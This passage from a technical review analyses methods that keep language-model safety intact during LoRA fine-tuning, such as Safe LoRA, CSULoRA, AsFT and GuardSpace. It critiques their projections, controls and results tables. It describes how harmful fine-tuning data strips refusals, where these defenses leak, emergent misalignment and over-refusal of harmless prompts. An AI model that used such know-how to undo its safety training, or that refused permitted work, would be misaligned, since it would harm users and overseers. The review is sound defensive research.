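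Measurements of sensitivity support the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues computed Fisher matrices for a set of refusals and for answers to science questions. The largest eigenvalues made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science answers, so refusals depended more heavily on a few directions. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the top eigenvalue in the last layer's MLP output matrix grew 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science answers. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradient from a single refusal example closely approximates the gradient from a batch of safety examples.

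Both results may have a simpler explanation. Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, while answers to science questions vary. Training on similar sentences should produce similar gradients, whether or not the model has a separate safety mechanism. A better comparison would use harmless answers that are just as repetitive, such as a fixed greeting.

Other researchers have added safety to a model with little loss of ability. *LSSF* (2026) takes the weight change from further training on jailbreak data and keeps only its leading low-rank part. Adding this part to a model made it safer with little harm to its general performance. The full change also contained drift that hurt general performance. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead keeps safety gradients perpendicular to directions that represent general ability. With two such directions protected, Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.2%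 on MMLU after safety training, down from 73.5%.

Mou and colleagues make the most direct case. They trained aligned models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, with no general data to protect other skills, and compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same examples. Each cell below gives the score before training, after LoRA and after full fine-tuning. The jailbreak column shows the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a public test set.

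| Model | Jailbreak success (%) | MMLU (%) | Competition math (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.30 / 0.45 / 0.05 | 54.5 / 53.5 / 9.3 | 45.8 / 45.6 / 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05 / 7.80 / 0.05 | 70.4 / 69.5 / 67.2 | 71.2 / 70.2 / 60.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.70 / 7.15 / 0.00 | 56.8 / 53.4 / 6.3 | 10.0 / 12.6 / 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.55 / 6.10 / 0.10 | 75.5 / 73.3 / 45.2 | 74.8 / 71.0 / 59.4 |

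LoRA stopped most of the successful jailbreaks in all four models and lowered general-ability scores modestly, with the largest drops in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Full fine-tuning stopped nearly all the jailbreaks but lowered the scores far more. Models that score 6% or 9% on MMLU must often be failing to give a valid answer, since guessing on its four-option questions would score 25%, so some of the drop probably isn't lost knowledge. Mou and colleagues found that the fully trained models frequently refused harmless instructions. They don't report an over-refusal rate for the LoRA models, which is a serious gap for a method that trains only on refusals.

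### Does orthogonality explain the result?

Mou and colleagues attribute the small loss of general ability in LoRA safety training to the directions of its weight updates. For each matrix, they took the eight leading input directions of the update and the eight of the original weights, then found the largest cosine between the two sets. It was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They argue that when the two subspaces are orthogonal, the safety update and the model's existing computation don't interfere with each other.

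A cosine below 0.1 is close to what chance would produce. Comparing eight directions with eight others gives 64 cosines per matrix, and Llama-3.1-8B has 224 such matrices. Among that many random cosines in 4,096 dimensions, the largest would be about 0.06. LoRA's update therefore overlapped with the model's main directions about as little as a random update would have. Full fine-tuning's large overlap with them is more surprising.

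Eight directions also can't represent all of the model's knowledge. A weight matrix typically responds to inputs in all, or nearly all, of its input dimensions, so an update perpendicular to every direction the matrix uses would respond to almost no inputs. The argument for non-interference therefore covers only the few directions compared, and the model's knowledge could depend on thousands of others.

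LoRA can even cause damage through directions that look new. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that matrices trained with LoRA often contain "intruder dimensions", strong singular directions with a low cosine to every singular direction of the original matrix. An intruder dimension can still lie in the space that the original directions span. For example, a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.016 with each one.

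Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether the intruders mattered by scaling them down after training. In a Llama-2 7B model trained on math, shrinking the top intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Near-orthogonal directions had therefore interfered with the model's earlier abilities. An update's strength matters as well as its angle. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) calculates from the original weights how strong an update to each layer must be before an intruder appears.

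Two other measurements support Mou and colleagues' claim better than the cosines do. Their LoRA training shifted activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, even though its weight updates were larger in most layers. This is direct evidence of a selective effect. They also trained LoRA updates on 4,000 finance or programming examples, and these reduced general performance more than the safety update did. So LoRA alone doesn't explain why the safety update reduced general performance so little, although the result might depend on the particular datasets.

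### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the conflict comes from comparing different kinds of update. Ponkshe and colleagues studied an alignment update that contains new skills as well as refusal. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, alignment training raised math accuracy from 21% to 47%, so the main directions of the update are probably useful for learning more math. Mou and colleagues started from models that already had these skills and trained only refusal, so their update was much less likely to contain anything else.

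The two groups also tested for different losses of ability. Mou and colleagues tested whether a model keeps its existing abilities when it learns to refuse more, while Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether a model can keep a new skill when a filter removes harmful learning from the same update. A model could pass the first test and fail the second.

Interventions on activations and on weights can also have different effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied models that start to misbehave broadly after narrow fine-tuning. Removing one subspace from the activations throughout training reduced the rate of broad misalignment to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Applying the same projection to the weight gradients had no effect. A random subspace is a weak control here too, but the contrast shows how a subspace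 can matter for behavior even when removing it from the weight updates has no effect, because updates can still change the activations in that subspace through the inputs to later layers.

The two groups still disagree about whether safety has a subspace that other training seldom needs. Neither ran the most informative test, which would project new math and harmful updates onto the subspace of a refusal-only LoRA update and compare the effects with those of projecting onto random subspaces. If removing the refusal subspace weakened the harmful update much more than the math update, a filter could use the subspace.

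The existing evidence is a bigger problem for defenses such as Safe LoRA, which use the difference between the aligned and base models to identify what matters for safety. If Ponkshe and colleagues are right about that difference, these defenses should reduce harm mainly by weakening the update, and the model should lose a similar share of what it was trained to learn.

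## Can a finished LoRA update be projected back to safety?

Safe LoRA, the best-known filter of this kind, edits a LoRA update after training. It needs only the weights of the aligned model and its base model, with no prompts or further training. It therefore takes little compute, and it is a convenient test of whether such filters remove something specific to harm or just weaken whatever the model has learned.

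### How Safe LoRA works

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, treat each weight matrix separately:

1. Subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get V = W_aligned − W_base.
2. Build the square matrix C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
3. Multiply the LoRA update ΔW by C, and compute the cosine between ΔW and CΔW, reading each as one long vector.
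4. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave ΔW alone.

Developers can also skip the threshold and replace a fixed number of updates, starting with those that have the lowest cosines. The method is based on the hypothesis that V contains the changes that made the model safe, and that an update has departed from those changes if C changes its direction a lot.

Hsu and colleagues trained LoRA updates for two attention matrices in each layer, or 64 matrices in Llama-2-7B. One training set contained only 100 harmful examples, another mixed those 100 with 1,000 dialogue summaries, and a third was Alpaca. Each cell below gives results for the starting model, ordinary LoRA, and Safe LoRA, in that order. Task quality is either a score from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general chat, or the word overlap with reference summaries.

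| Model and training data | ASR | Task quality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, harmful only | 3.0% / 95.8% / 3.0% | 6.31 / 4.54 / 6.34 |
| Llama-3-8B, harmful only | 7.3% / 94.9% / 6.4% | 5.18 / 5.85 / 5.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries and harmful | 3.0% / 45.5% / 8.8% | 34.0% / 50.7% / 49.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, summaries and harmful | 6.4% / 20.6% / 10.3% | 28.7% / 49.4% / 49.0% |
| Gemma, summaries and harmful | 2.1% / 93.3% / 32.4% | 32.4% / 50.0% / 46.5% |
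| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 3.0% / 86.7% / 6.7% | 6.31 / 5.06 / 5.62 |

The ASR figures come from a keyword search, which counts any reply without a listed phrase as a successful attack. The list includes "illegal" and "Hello!", so a reply that called a request illegal and then answered it would count as a refusal. The search probably also counts some harmless replies as successful attacks. After Alpaca training, it counted 86.7% of replies as successful attacks, but GPT-4 rated the replies' average harmfulness at only 2.25 out of 5. Safe LoRA lowered that average to 1.09, and both measures improved by a large amount.

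### A matrix that is not a projection

A true projection multiplies each direction inside its subspace by 1 and each perpendicular direction by 0. The Safe LoRA paper gives the correct formula for projecting onto the space that V's columns span:

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

It offers C as a faster approximation, which takes 0.009 seconds to build instead of 2.17. But C instead multiplies each of V's output directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is V's singular value for that direction.

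If V is the diagonal matrix diag(0.3, 0.04), then ‖V‖ is about 0.303, and C multiplies the two coordinate directions by about 0.30 and 0.005. The exact projection leaves both directions unchanged because V's columns span the whole plane.

Suppose a one-column update writes 0.2 along the first direction and 1 along the second. C turns it into (0.059, 0.005), which has a cosine of 0.28 with the original update. This is below τ = 0.35, the threshold in the Llama-2 summary experiment, so Safe LoRA would replace the update with one about 6% as long. The exact projection would leave the update unchanged, giving a cosine of 1.

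How much C scales an update also depends on how far alignment moved the weights. Doubling V doubles every multiplier, even though V still spans the same subspace. The cosine test can't detect this scaling because cosine ignores length. If V had 4,096 equal singular values and ‖V‖ were 4, C would shrink every update about a thousandfold, but the cosine would be exactly 1, so Safe LoRA would keep the update at full strength.

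The exact formula has the opposite problem. The matrices that Safe LoRA edits in Llama-2-7B are square. If V has full rank, as the difference between two fully trained checkpoints normally would, its columns span the entire output space. Ĉ is then the identity matrix, so the projection leaves the LoRA update unchanged.

Yet Hsu and colleagues report that Ĉ worked nearly as well as C. After training on harmful examples alone, Llama-2's average harmfulness was 4.66 without repair, 1.18 with Ĉ and 1.055 with C. Exact arithmetic on a full-rank V can't produce the 1.18, so either V had a lower rank than expected or inverting VᵀV introduced large rounding errors. The main Llama-2 result for harmful data matches the figures for C, so the evidence for Safe LoRA mostly concerns C.

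### How much of the benefit comes from shrinking?

If a filter shrinks an update to almost nothing, the result is close to the starting model, which refuses harmful requests. The filter could therefore restore safety without identifying any direction that matters for safety.

In the runs on purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues replaced the update in every matrix. The repaired Llama-2 had the same attack success rate as the starting model and almost the same MT-Bench score. Deleting the update would have matched the starting model exactly. Although the outcome was good, it is a poor test of whether the method can remove harmful changes while keeping useful ones, because this update contained nothing worth keeping.

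The summarization runs are better evidence. In Llama-2, replacing 7 of the 64 updates removed most of the added harm and kept nearly all of the gain in summarization. When half of the training data was harmful, Hsu and colleagues replaced 34 updates. ASR fell from 80.9% to 10.3%, and the summary score was 49.7%, compared with 48.2% before the repair. So an edit can remove most of the harm while preserving performance on the task. But a uniformly weaker update might have the same effect, if a model needs less of the update to write better summaries than to comply with harmful requests.

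The number of replaced updates also rose with the share of harmful data, from 7 when 10% of the data was harmful to 18 at 30% and 34 at 50%. A developer who doesn't know how much of the data is harmful would have trouble choosing how many updates to replace.

Hsu and colleagues also built V using a model they had made unsafe by harmful fine-tuning, in place of the base model. Models repaired with either version of V were about equally safe. The researchers take this as a sign that the base model is a good substitute for an unsafe one. We would also expect this result if the exact directions in V mattered little.

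A simple control would help to separate these explanations. In each matrix that Safe LoRA edits, multiply the original update by one number,

s = ‖CΔW‖ / ‖ΔW‖.

The scaled update sΔW has the same length as Safe LoRA's version but keeps the original direction. Researchers could also scale the update from full strength to zero, recording harm and task accuracy at each step. Safe LoRA's directions are useful only if it produces less harm than a scaled update with the same accuracy.

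Two updates of equal length can change a model's outputs by different amounts. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) used controls of this kind on 18 LoRA checkpoints to test an edit unrelated to safety. Controls matched only on length had a median of 2.88 times the "functional energy" of the edited updates. Controls matched on functional energy reproduced much of the edit's benefit. A fair test of Safe LoRA would therefore also match how much the two updates change the model's outputs on ordinary prompts.

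Another useful control would keep V's singular values but replace its directions with random ones. C would then have the same multipliers but contain no information about alignment. The Safe LoRA paper reports neither control.

### Deleting the update instead

The nearest thing to such a control comes from a method that deletes updates. Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, compute the distance between each update and its projection,

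‖ΔW − PΔW‖,

where P has the same exact formula as Ĉ. Their method, SPLoRA, then deletes the updates of the ten matrices with the largest distances. The paper converts the distances into a more elaborate score by subtracting their average and rescaling by their spread. Both adjustments are the same for every matrix, so the ranking is the same as for the plain distance. Because a long update tends to be far from its projection, the method probably favors deleting the largest updates. (The full-rank problem applies here as well. For a square V of full rank, every distance would be zero.)

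Ao and colleagues also tested a variant that selects the same matrices but replaces each update with its projection instead of deleting it. Deletion gave a lower ASR in six of seven combinations of model and data, with about the same answer quality. For example, Llama-3-8B trained with ordinary LoRA on summaries and harmful examples had an ASR of 23.5%, compared with 9.1% with replacement and 8.9% with deletion. The part of the update that the projection kept therefore seems to have contributed little. The choice of matrices may still matter, but they report no comparison with ten matrices chosen at random.

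Deleting more updates did not steadily bring ASR closer to the starting model's level. For Llama-2, ASR was 7.9% with 5 deletions, 6.9% with 10, 7.6% with 15 and 8.6% with 20, compared with 5.2% in the starting model. Differences of a point or two between methods in these experiments may be noise.

Ao and Rumchurn (2025), in *S3LoRA*, drop the aligned and base models altogether. They score each update by how much one direction dominates it:

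largest singular value / sum of the leading singular values.

An update with singular values 6, 1 and 1 scores 0.75, and one with 3, 3 and 2 scores 0.375. S3LoRA deletes the ten updates with the highest scores, on the theory that such concentrated changes make a model unstable. (It first normalizes the rows and columns of the update so that outliers count for less.)

This score uses no information about safety. Reversing the sign of an update leaves the score unchanged, even though the reversed update might strengthen refusal where the original weakened it. Even so, S3LoRA did as well as the methods that use an alignment subspace. On Llama-2 after Alpaca training, it cut ASR from 25.3% to 4.8%, compared with 7.5% for Safe LoRA and 5.6% for SPLoRA. If these figures are right, most of the benefit doesn't depend on knowing what alignment changed.

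There are three reasons to be careful with these results. ASR again comes from a keyword search. In the paper's main test, on agent planning, ordinary LoRA had already lowered ASR from 3.7% to 2.4%, so there was no lost safety to restore. The five summary-overlap scores that Ao and Rumchurn report for Gemma-7B are identical to five that the SPLoRA paper reports for Llama-3-8B, so at least one table probably contains an error.

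### CSULoRA: shrinking by blocks

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, make the shrinkage explicit and gradual. Safe LoRA's matrix acts only on what an update writes. CSULoRA also considers what it reads. It takes enough of V's leading directions to cover 95% of V's energy, and forms one projection for outputs, P_L, and one for inputs, P_R. These are true projections. Together they split the update into four blocks:

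- P_LΔWP_R, inside both alignment subspaces
- P_LΔW(I − P_R), inside the output subspace only
- (I − P_L)ΔWP_R, inside the input subspace only
- (I − P_L)ΔW(I − P_R), outside both

CSULoRA keeps the block inside both subspaces as it is. For each of the others, it looks for a new block X that stays close to the old block D but pays a penalty λ for its size, by minimizing

½‖X − D‖² + ½λ‖X‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives X − D + λX = 0, so X = D/(1 + λ). The penalty is

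λ = E / (E_inside + 0.05 × E_total),

where E is the squared size of the block, E_inside that of the block inside both subspaces and E_total that of the whole update. Finally, an SVD reduces the corrected update to its original rank so that it fits into the same two LoRA matrices.

For example, suppose the four blocks have squared sizes 4, 1, 1 and 4. The denominator is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, so CSULoRA multiplies the two mixed blocks by 0.82 and the outside block by 0.53. If the whole update lay outside both subspaces, λ would be 20 and CSULoRA would keep only about 5% of the update's length.

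CSULoRA is smoother than a threshold, but it still shrinks updates that have nothing to do with harm. If each alignment subspace covered 30% of the available dimensions, a random update would have about 9% of its energy inside both, and CSULoRA would reduce it to about 43% of its length. The paper doesn't include a size-matched control, which is as necessary here as it is for Safe LoRA.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 harmful examples. In the table, "task" is the average score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and ASR is measured on AdvBench.

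| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, task | Llama-3.2-3B, ASR | Gemma-3-4B, task | Gemma-3-4B, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.6% | 2.7% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| LoRA | 83.0% | 60.6% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| SPLoRA | 81.2% | 52.3% | 86.8% | 50.2% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.4% |

CSULoRA removed essentially all the added harm in both models. Llama lost about 40% of its task gain, and Gemma lost none. The Gemma result is the most encouraging in this line of work, although scaling down the whole update uniformly might have achieved it too. An attack success rate below the starting model's isn't strong evidence of extra safety, because the difference is five or six of AdvBench's 520 prompts.

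SPLoRA did far worse in Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' tests than in its own paper. At a threshold of 0.5, Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but not on Llama. This difference is unsurprising because the cosine compared with the threshold depends on V's singular values, which vary between models. They also tried a threshold of 0.35, at which Safe LoRA edited very few matrices.

The study used one training seed, detected refusals by searching for refusal phrases, and did not measure over-refusal. The paper acknowledges that the alignment subspace is only a proxy that may mix safety with other learning. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* raises the same objection.

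### Safe LoRA across models and datasets

Vishnubhotla and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada tested how benign fine-tuning affects four Llama and Qwen models. They compared Safe LoRA with ordinary LoRA on the four of their five datasets whose answers a program can check. For each model and dataset, they tried two LoRA ranks and two choices of which matrices to train, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. They then used Llama Guard to classify the models' replies to 1,840 unsafe prompts.

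The next table compares the most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint with the most accurate LoRA checkpoint. Each cell gives the change in task accuracy, then the change in the share of harmful replies, both in percentage points.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-4b | Qwen-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −3.1 / −4.0 | −0.7 / −3.8 | +6.3 / −1.5 | +4.8 / −1.2 |
| Science with reasoning | −8.0 / −2.5 | −4.1 / +3.1 | +1.5 / −5.8 | −1.8 / +4.0 |
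| ARC | −1.0 / −5.9 | 0.0 / −1.3 | −1.0 / −43.0 | +0.8 / −17.1 |
| BoolQ | −0.8 / 0.0 | −0.1 / +2.2 | −0.1 / 0.0 | −0.4 / +1.1 |

The harmful share fell in ten cases, rose in four and stayed about the same in two. Accuracy fell in eleven, though often by less than a point. The largest drop was 8 points, for the smallest model on science questions.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also chose the Safe LoRA checkpoint with the fewest harmful replies, and it gave fewer than ordinary LoRA in 15 of the 16 cases. This comparison favors Safe LoRA, because the LoRA checkpoint was still the one with the highest accuracy. The exception was Qwen-3-8b on science questions, where the safest Safe LoRA checkpoint gave slightly more harmful replies than LoRA (6.6% compared with 5.7%) and was nearly 10 points less accurate.

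In that case, ordinary fine-tuning had left the model slightly safer than it started, at 5.7% compared with 6.8%. The most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint was less safe than either, at 9.7%. A filter that pulls the model back toward its starting point would undo some of the safety gain from fine-tuning, but that alone can't explain a result well above the starting model's.

The two biggest improvements, for the Qwen models on ARC, are hard to interpret because training on this multiple-choice dataset left models answering safety prompts with single letters, many of which Llama Guard marked as unsafe. Similarly, after training on BoolQ, Llama-3.1-8B replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard marked this as unsafe too. For Qwen-3-4b, the harmful share tended to rise with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to another language model's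 predictions. Much of Safe LoRA's 43-point improvement may therefore come from the model writing full sentences again.

Even when replies are coherent, measured safety can depend on the test. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the starting model on SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on prompts drawn from BeaverTails. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, a second judge, which checks whether the model complied instead of whether the reply was harmful, sometimes gave the opposite trend. Harm also tended to rise in the first two epochs and fall later, so a defense can look better or worse depending on when training stops.

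### Safe LoRA after three tasks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied Safe LoRA to models fine-tuned in sequence on programming, German summarization and science questions. They took the updates saved from ordinary fine-tuning, added them to the model in order and filtered each with τ = 0.5. They measured over-refusal on a set of difficult harmless prompts. The figures below are averages over three task orders.

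| Llama-3-8B | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| After Safe LoRA | 20.3% | 43.7% |

Safe LoRA undid about 55% of the change in ASR and 53% of the change in over-refusal, roughly what we would expect if it had moved the model halfway back to where it started. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado describe this as a trade-off, since fewer harmful answers came with more refusals of harmless requests, but the starting model refused even more of those requests. The results give little sign that Safe LoRA can restore wanted refusals without also restoring unwanted ones.

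At the same threshold, Safe LoRA did not help Mistral-7B. Its average ASR was 52.1% at the start, 69.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 72.4% after filtering. For one task order, the researchers tried other thresholds:

| Threshold | Mistral-7B ASR |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.5% |
| 0.3 | 72.9% |
| 0.5 | 77.5% |
| 1.0 | 50.4% |

Since a cosine can't exceed 1, a threshold of 1.0 replaces every update. Mistral then answered 121 of the 240 harmful prompts harmfully, compared with 125 for the starting model. Again, the filtered model behaved much like one that had never learned the three tasks. Filtering only the ten matrices with the lowest cosines had little effect in either model. The average ASR was 74.7% for Mistral and 36.5% for Llama.

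The setup may have put Safe LoRA at a disadvantage. Each later update was trained on top of an unfiltered model, so it may not have suited the filtered one, and the researchers did not tune the threshold for each model. They also did not measure task performance after filtering, so we can't tell whether the safer models could still perform the tasks they were fine-tuned for.

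## Can training be kept out of the safety subspace?

Safe LoRA removes parts of a weight update after training has fitted the whole update to the task. A restriction applied during training lets the optimizer search for another way to learn the task. ProCon and RefusalGuard apply such restrictions through penalties on activations. The methods in this section instead restrict the weight update directly. Some limit which outputs it can change, some limit which inputs it can respond to, and others restrict individual training steps.

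### SaLoRA: restricting what the update writes

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) first looked for damage caused by LoRA. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the activations at one layer, to recognize harmful prompts paired with safe answers in Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they applied the same probes to versions of the model fine-tuned with LoRA, accuracy fell by more than 10% at each layer. This measurement is anchored to the original model, so the information may have moved rather than vanished.

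SaLoRA adds a fixed matrix to each adapter to keep these features in place. Li and colleagues run about 300 harmful prompts and their safe answers through the aligned model, collect the outputs of each weight matrix W, and use SVD to find the leading output directions. If the columns of U_h are those directions, the fixed safety module is

C = I − U_hU_hᵀ,

and the adapter changes the layer's output by

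C(BA − B₀A₀)x,

where B₀ and A₀ are the starting values of B and A. Because C never changes, the adapter can't write anything along the protected directions, whatever B and A become.

C also alters the gradients that reach B and A, which makes training harder. SaLoRA therefore doesn't start B at zero, as ordinary LoRA does. It takes W_r, the best rank-r approximation of W, and keeps the part that writes to the output directions most active on the new task:

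B₀A₀ = U_tU_tᵀW_r.

The columns of U_t are the leading output directions on a small sample of the fine-tuning data.

The weakness of this design is that a change perpendicular to the old outputs can still stop the model from refusing. In the earlier toy layer, where the model refuses when the first number is larger than the second, an update moved harmful prompts from (3, 1) to (3, 3). SaLoRA's module would protect the direction of (3, 1) by turning the change (0, 2) into (−0.6, 1.8), which is perpendicular to (3, 1). Harmful prompts would then land at (2.4, 2.8), where the second number is larger, so the model would stop refusing them.

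### AsFT: staying near the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, use the same weight difference as Safe LoRA, d = W_aligned − W_base, but apply it during training. They split the update into a part along d and a remainder, and penalize the remainder:

L = L_task + λ‖(I − C_d)ΔW‖², where C_d = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ.

Yang and colleagues support this penalty with an experiment in which they moved a model's weights in different directions and measured how far they could go before safety broke down. They could move Llama-2's weights about 13 times as far along d as along the direction of a harmful fine-tuning update. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2. They call the region in which the model stays safe a "narrow safety basin", which is long in the direction of d and narrow across it.

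AsFT also found that harmful updates were almost perpendicular to d, with an average cosine of 0.0006, and concluded that the directions perpendicular to d are the dangerous ones. That doesn't follow, because with billions of weights, most harmless updates would be nearly perpendicular to d as well. The earlier work on safety basins that AsFT builds on found that models stay safe under moderate random changes, and such changes are also almost entirely perpendicular to d.

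It's also unclear how much the penalty depends on d. If d is one long vector, C_d projects onto a single line and the penalty applies to every other dimension, so it is almost the same as λ‖ΔW‖², which keeps the whole update small. If d is the difference for one weight matrix, the formula is the exact projection from the Safe LoRA paper, so the penalty is always zero for a square matrix of full rank. The penalty clearly had an effect in the experiments, so it may have worked largely by keeping updates small.

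In an ablation, Yang and colleagues penalized movement along d instead, and harm stayed high at every penalty strength. They take this as evidence that movement along d is safe. But if very little of the update lies along d, penalizing that part would have almost no effect whether or not it is safe, so the ablation is inconclusive. A useful control would be a plain penalty on the length of the update.

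In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Their harmful score is the share of replies to new malicious prompts that a moderation model marks as unsafe. Averaged over four tasks, this score was 35.5% after ordinary LoRA, 14.5% after Safe LoRA and 6.9% after AsFT. The average task score was 65.6% after AsFT and 63.1% after ordinary LoRA.

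They also tested a version for developers who don't have the base model. It finds harmful directions by fine-tuning on harmful data, then steers training away from them. On a news-classification task, this version lowered the average harmful score from 14.8% to 9.0%, while standard AsFT lowered it to 3.2%. So restricting the directions known to be harmful did less than restricting nearly everything, which again fits the idea that AsFT works by limiting the size of the update. (Another possibility is that the harmful samples revealed only some of the harmful directions.)

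### The null-space guarantee

AsFT allows movement along its direction and discourages it elsewhere, while null-space methods prevent the update from acting in their subspace. The same update can satisfy both rules because the two subspaces are different objects. AsFT's direction comes from comparing the weights of two checkpoints. A null-space method records the inputs to a weight matrix while the model processes harmful prompts, and protects the subspace that those inputs span. AsFT's C_d multiplies ΔW from the left and so applies to the update's outputs, while a null-space projector multiplies ΔW from the right and so applies to the update's inputs.

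Let the columns of U be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the protected inputs, so that UᵀU = I. Replace the update ΔW with ΔW(I − UUᵀ). Any protected input can be written as x = Uc for some list of numbers c, and therefore

ΔW(I − UUᵀ)Uc = ΔW(Uc − UUᵀUc) = ΔW(Uc − Uc) = 0.

The layer's output on x is still Wx. The derivation doesn't depend on the values in ΔW, so this holds whatever values the optimizer gives B and A.

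In the toy layer, the activation was multiplied by the row A = (1, −1), and B added the result to the activation's second number. Protecting the input (3, 1) changes A to (0.4, −1.2). For harmful prompts, the result is now 0.4 × 3 − 1.2 × 1 = 0, so they stay at (3, 1) and the model still refuses them. But harmless prompts move from (1, 1) to (1, 0.2). Their first number is now larger than their second, so the model refuses them too. The guarantee only covers the protected inputs, so a model can satisfy it and still refuse many more harmless requests.

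### Where the guarantee stops

*SPACE-LoRA* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) works out the limits of this guarantee in a formal appendix. Its method helps a model learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones, by protecting the input directions that those earlier tasks used. The method isn't designed for safety, but the mathematics is the same.

One limit concerns inputs that are only partly inside the protected subspace. The adapter responds to the part outside, and the change in the layer's output can be as large as

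‖B‖ × ‖A‖ × ‖(I − UUᵀ)x‖,

leaving out LoRA's constant scaling factor. Here ‖B‖ and ‖A‖ are the most that each matrix can stretch a vector. Suppose an input of length 10 has 99% of its energy inside the subspace. The part outside has length 1. If B and A can each double a vector's length, the output may still change by as much as 4. Larger weights in B and A loosen the bound further, and training may well produce them if the useful task information outside the subspace is weak.

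The guarantee also applies to one weight matrix at a time. If every trained matrix has an exact projector, nothing changes for a prompt whose activations the researchers recorded, because the first matrix gives its old output, the next one receives its old input, and so on through the network. But a new harmful prompt will usually have activations partly outside the first protected subspace. The first matrix then gives a slightly different output, so the next one receives an input it would not have received in the aligned model. That input may lie further outside the next protected subspace, and the change can grow from layer to layer. Yoo and colleagues therefore warn that the result for one module does not guarantee that the whole network will forget nothing.

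Even for a recorded prompt, training just one earlier matrix without a projector could change the inputs to later matrices, so their projectors would no longer guarantee the same outputs. If only prompts are recorded, without answers, the projector also may not cover the new activations that each word of a refusal produces.

Protecting more directions reduces these leaks but leaves the adapter fewer inputs to learn from. Yoo and colleagues measured this trade-off in an image model trained on five tasks in sequence. Increasing the average number of protected directions per matrix from 90 to 517 cut forgetting from 7.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Final accuracy peaked at 79.1% with 211 protected directions and fell to 78.3% with 517.

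### GuardSpace: a null space for harmful prompts

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardSpace, which uses a null-space projector to protect refusal and combines it with a special starting point for the adapter.

For the starting point, they run harmful prompts through the aligned model and compute S = XXᵀ from the inputs X that reach each weight matrix. An SVD of WS ranks the components of W by how much they contribute on those prompts. GuardSpace freezes all but the 128 weakest components and uses those 128 as the initial values B₀ and A₀. The projector then makes the adapter give zero output on the harmful inputs, so the layer computes

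(W′ + BA(I − UUᵀ))x, where W′ = W − B₀A₀(I − UUᵀ).

The subtraction in W′ ensures that the model's behavior doesn't change before training begins.

The paper defines the null space as the input directions in which the harmful prompts have exactly zero energy. In practice there may be no such directions, because the projector uses 520 prompts by default. At 20 tokens each, these would supply 10,400 input vectors, which would normally span all 4,096 dimensions of the input space. A usable projector then has to treat directions with very little energy as if they had none, so the guarantee becomes approximate even for the prompts used to build the projector.

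Zhang and colleagues followed AsFT's setup, using 1,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on GSM8K math problems.

| Method | Harmful score | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| AsFT | 14.4% | 26.0% |
| GuardSpace without the projector | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| GuardSpace without the special starting point | 5.2% | 26.2% |
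| Full GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Almost all of the safety benefit comes from the projector. Freezing the safety-relevant components did very little on its own, which makes sense because the adapter's output is added to theirs and can cancel it. Something similar may explain why Wei and colleagues earlier found that freezing safety-critical weights gave little protection.

Averaged over math, sentiment and news classification, the harmful score was 2.4% for GuardSpace and 8.1% for AsFT. The gap widened as the share of harmful data grew. In the math runs, AsFT's score rose from 2.4% with clean data to 20.8% when a fifth of the data was harmful, while GuardSpace's stayed between 1.2% and 3.6%. We would expect this from the design, because an adapter that barely responds to harmful prompts can't learn much from examples of answering them.

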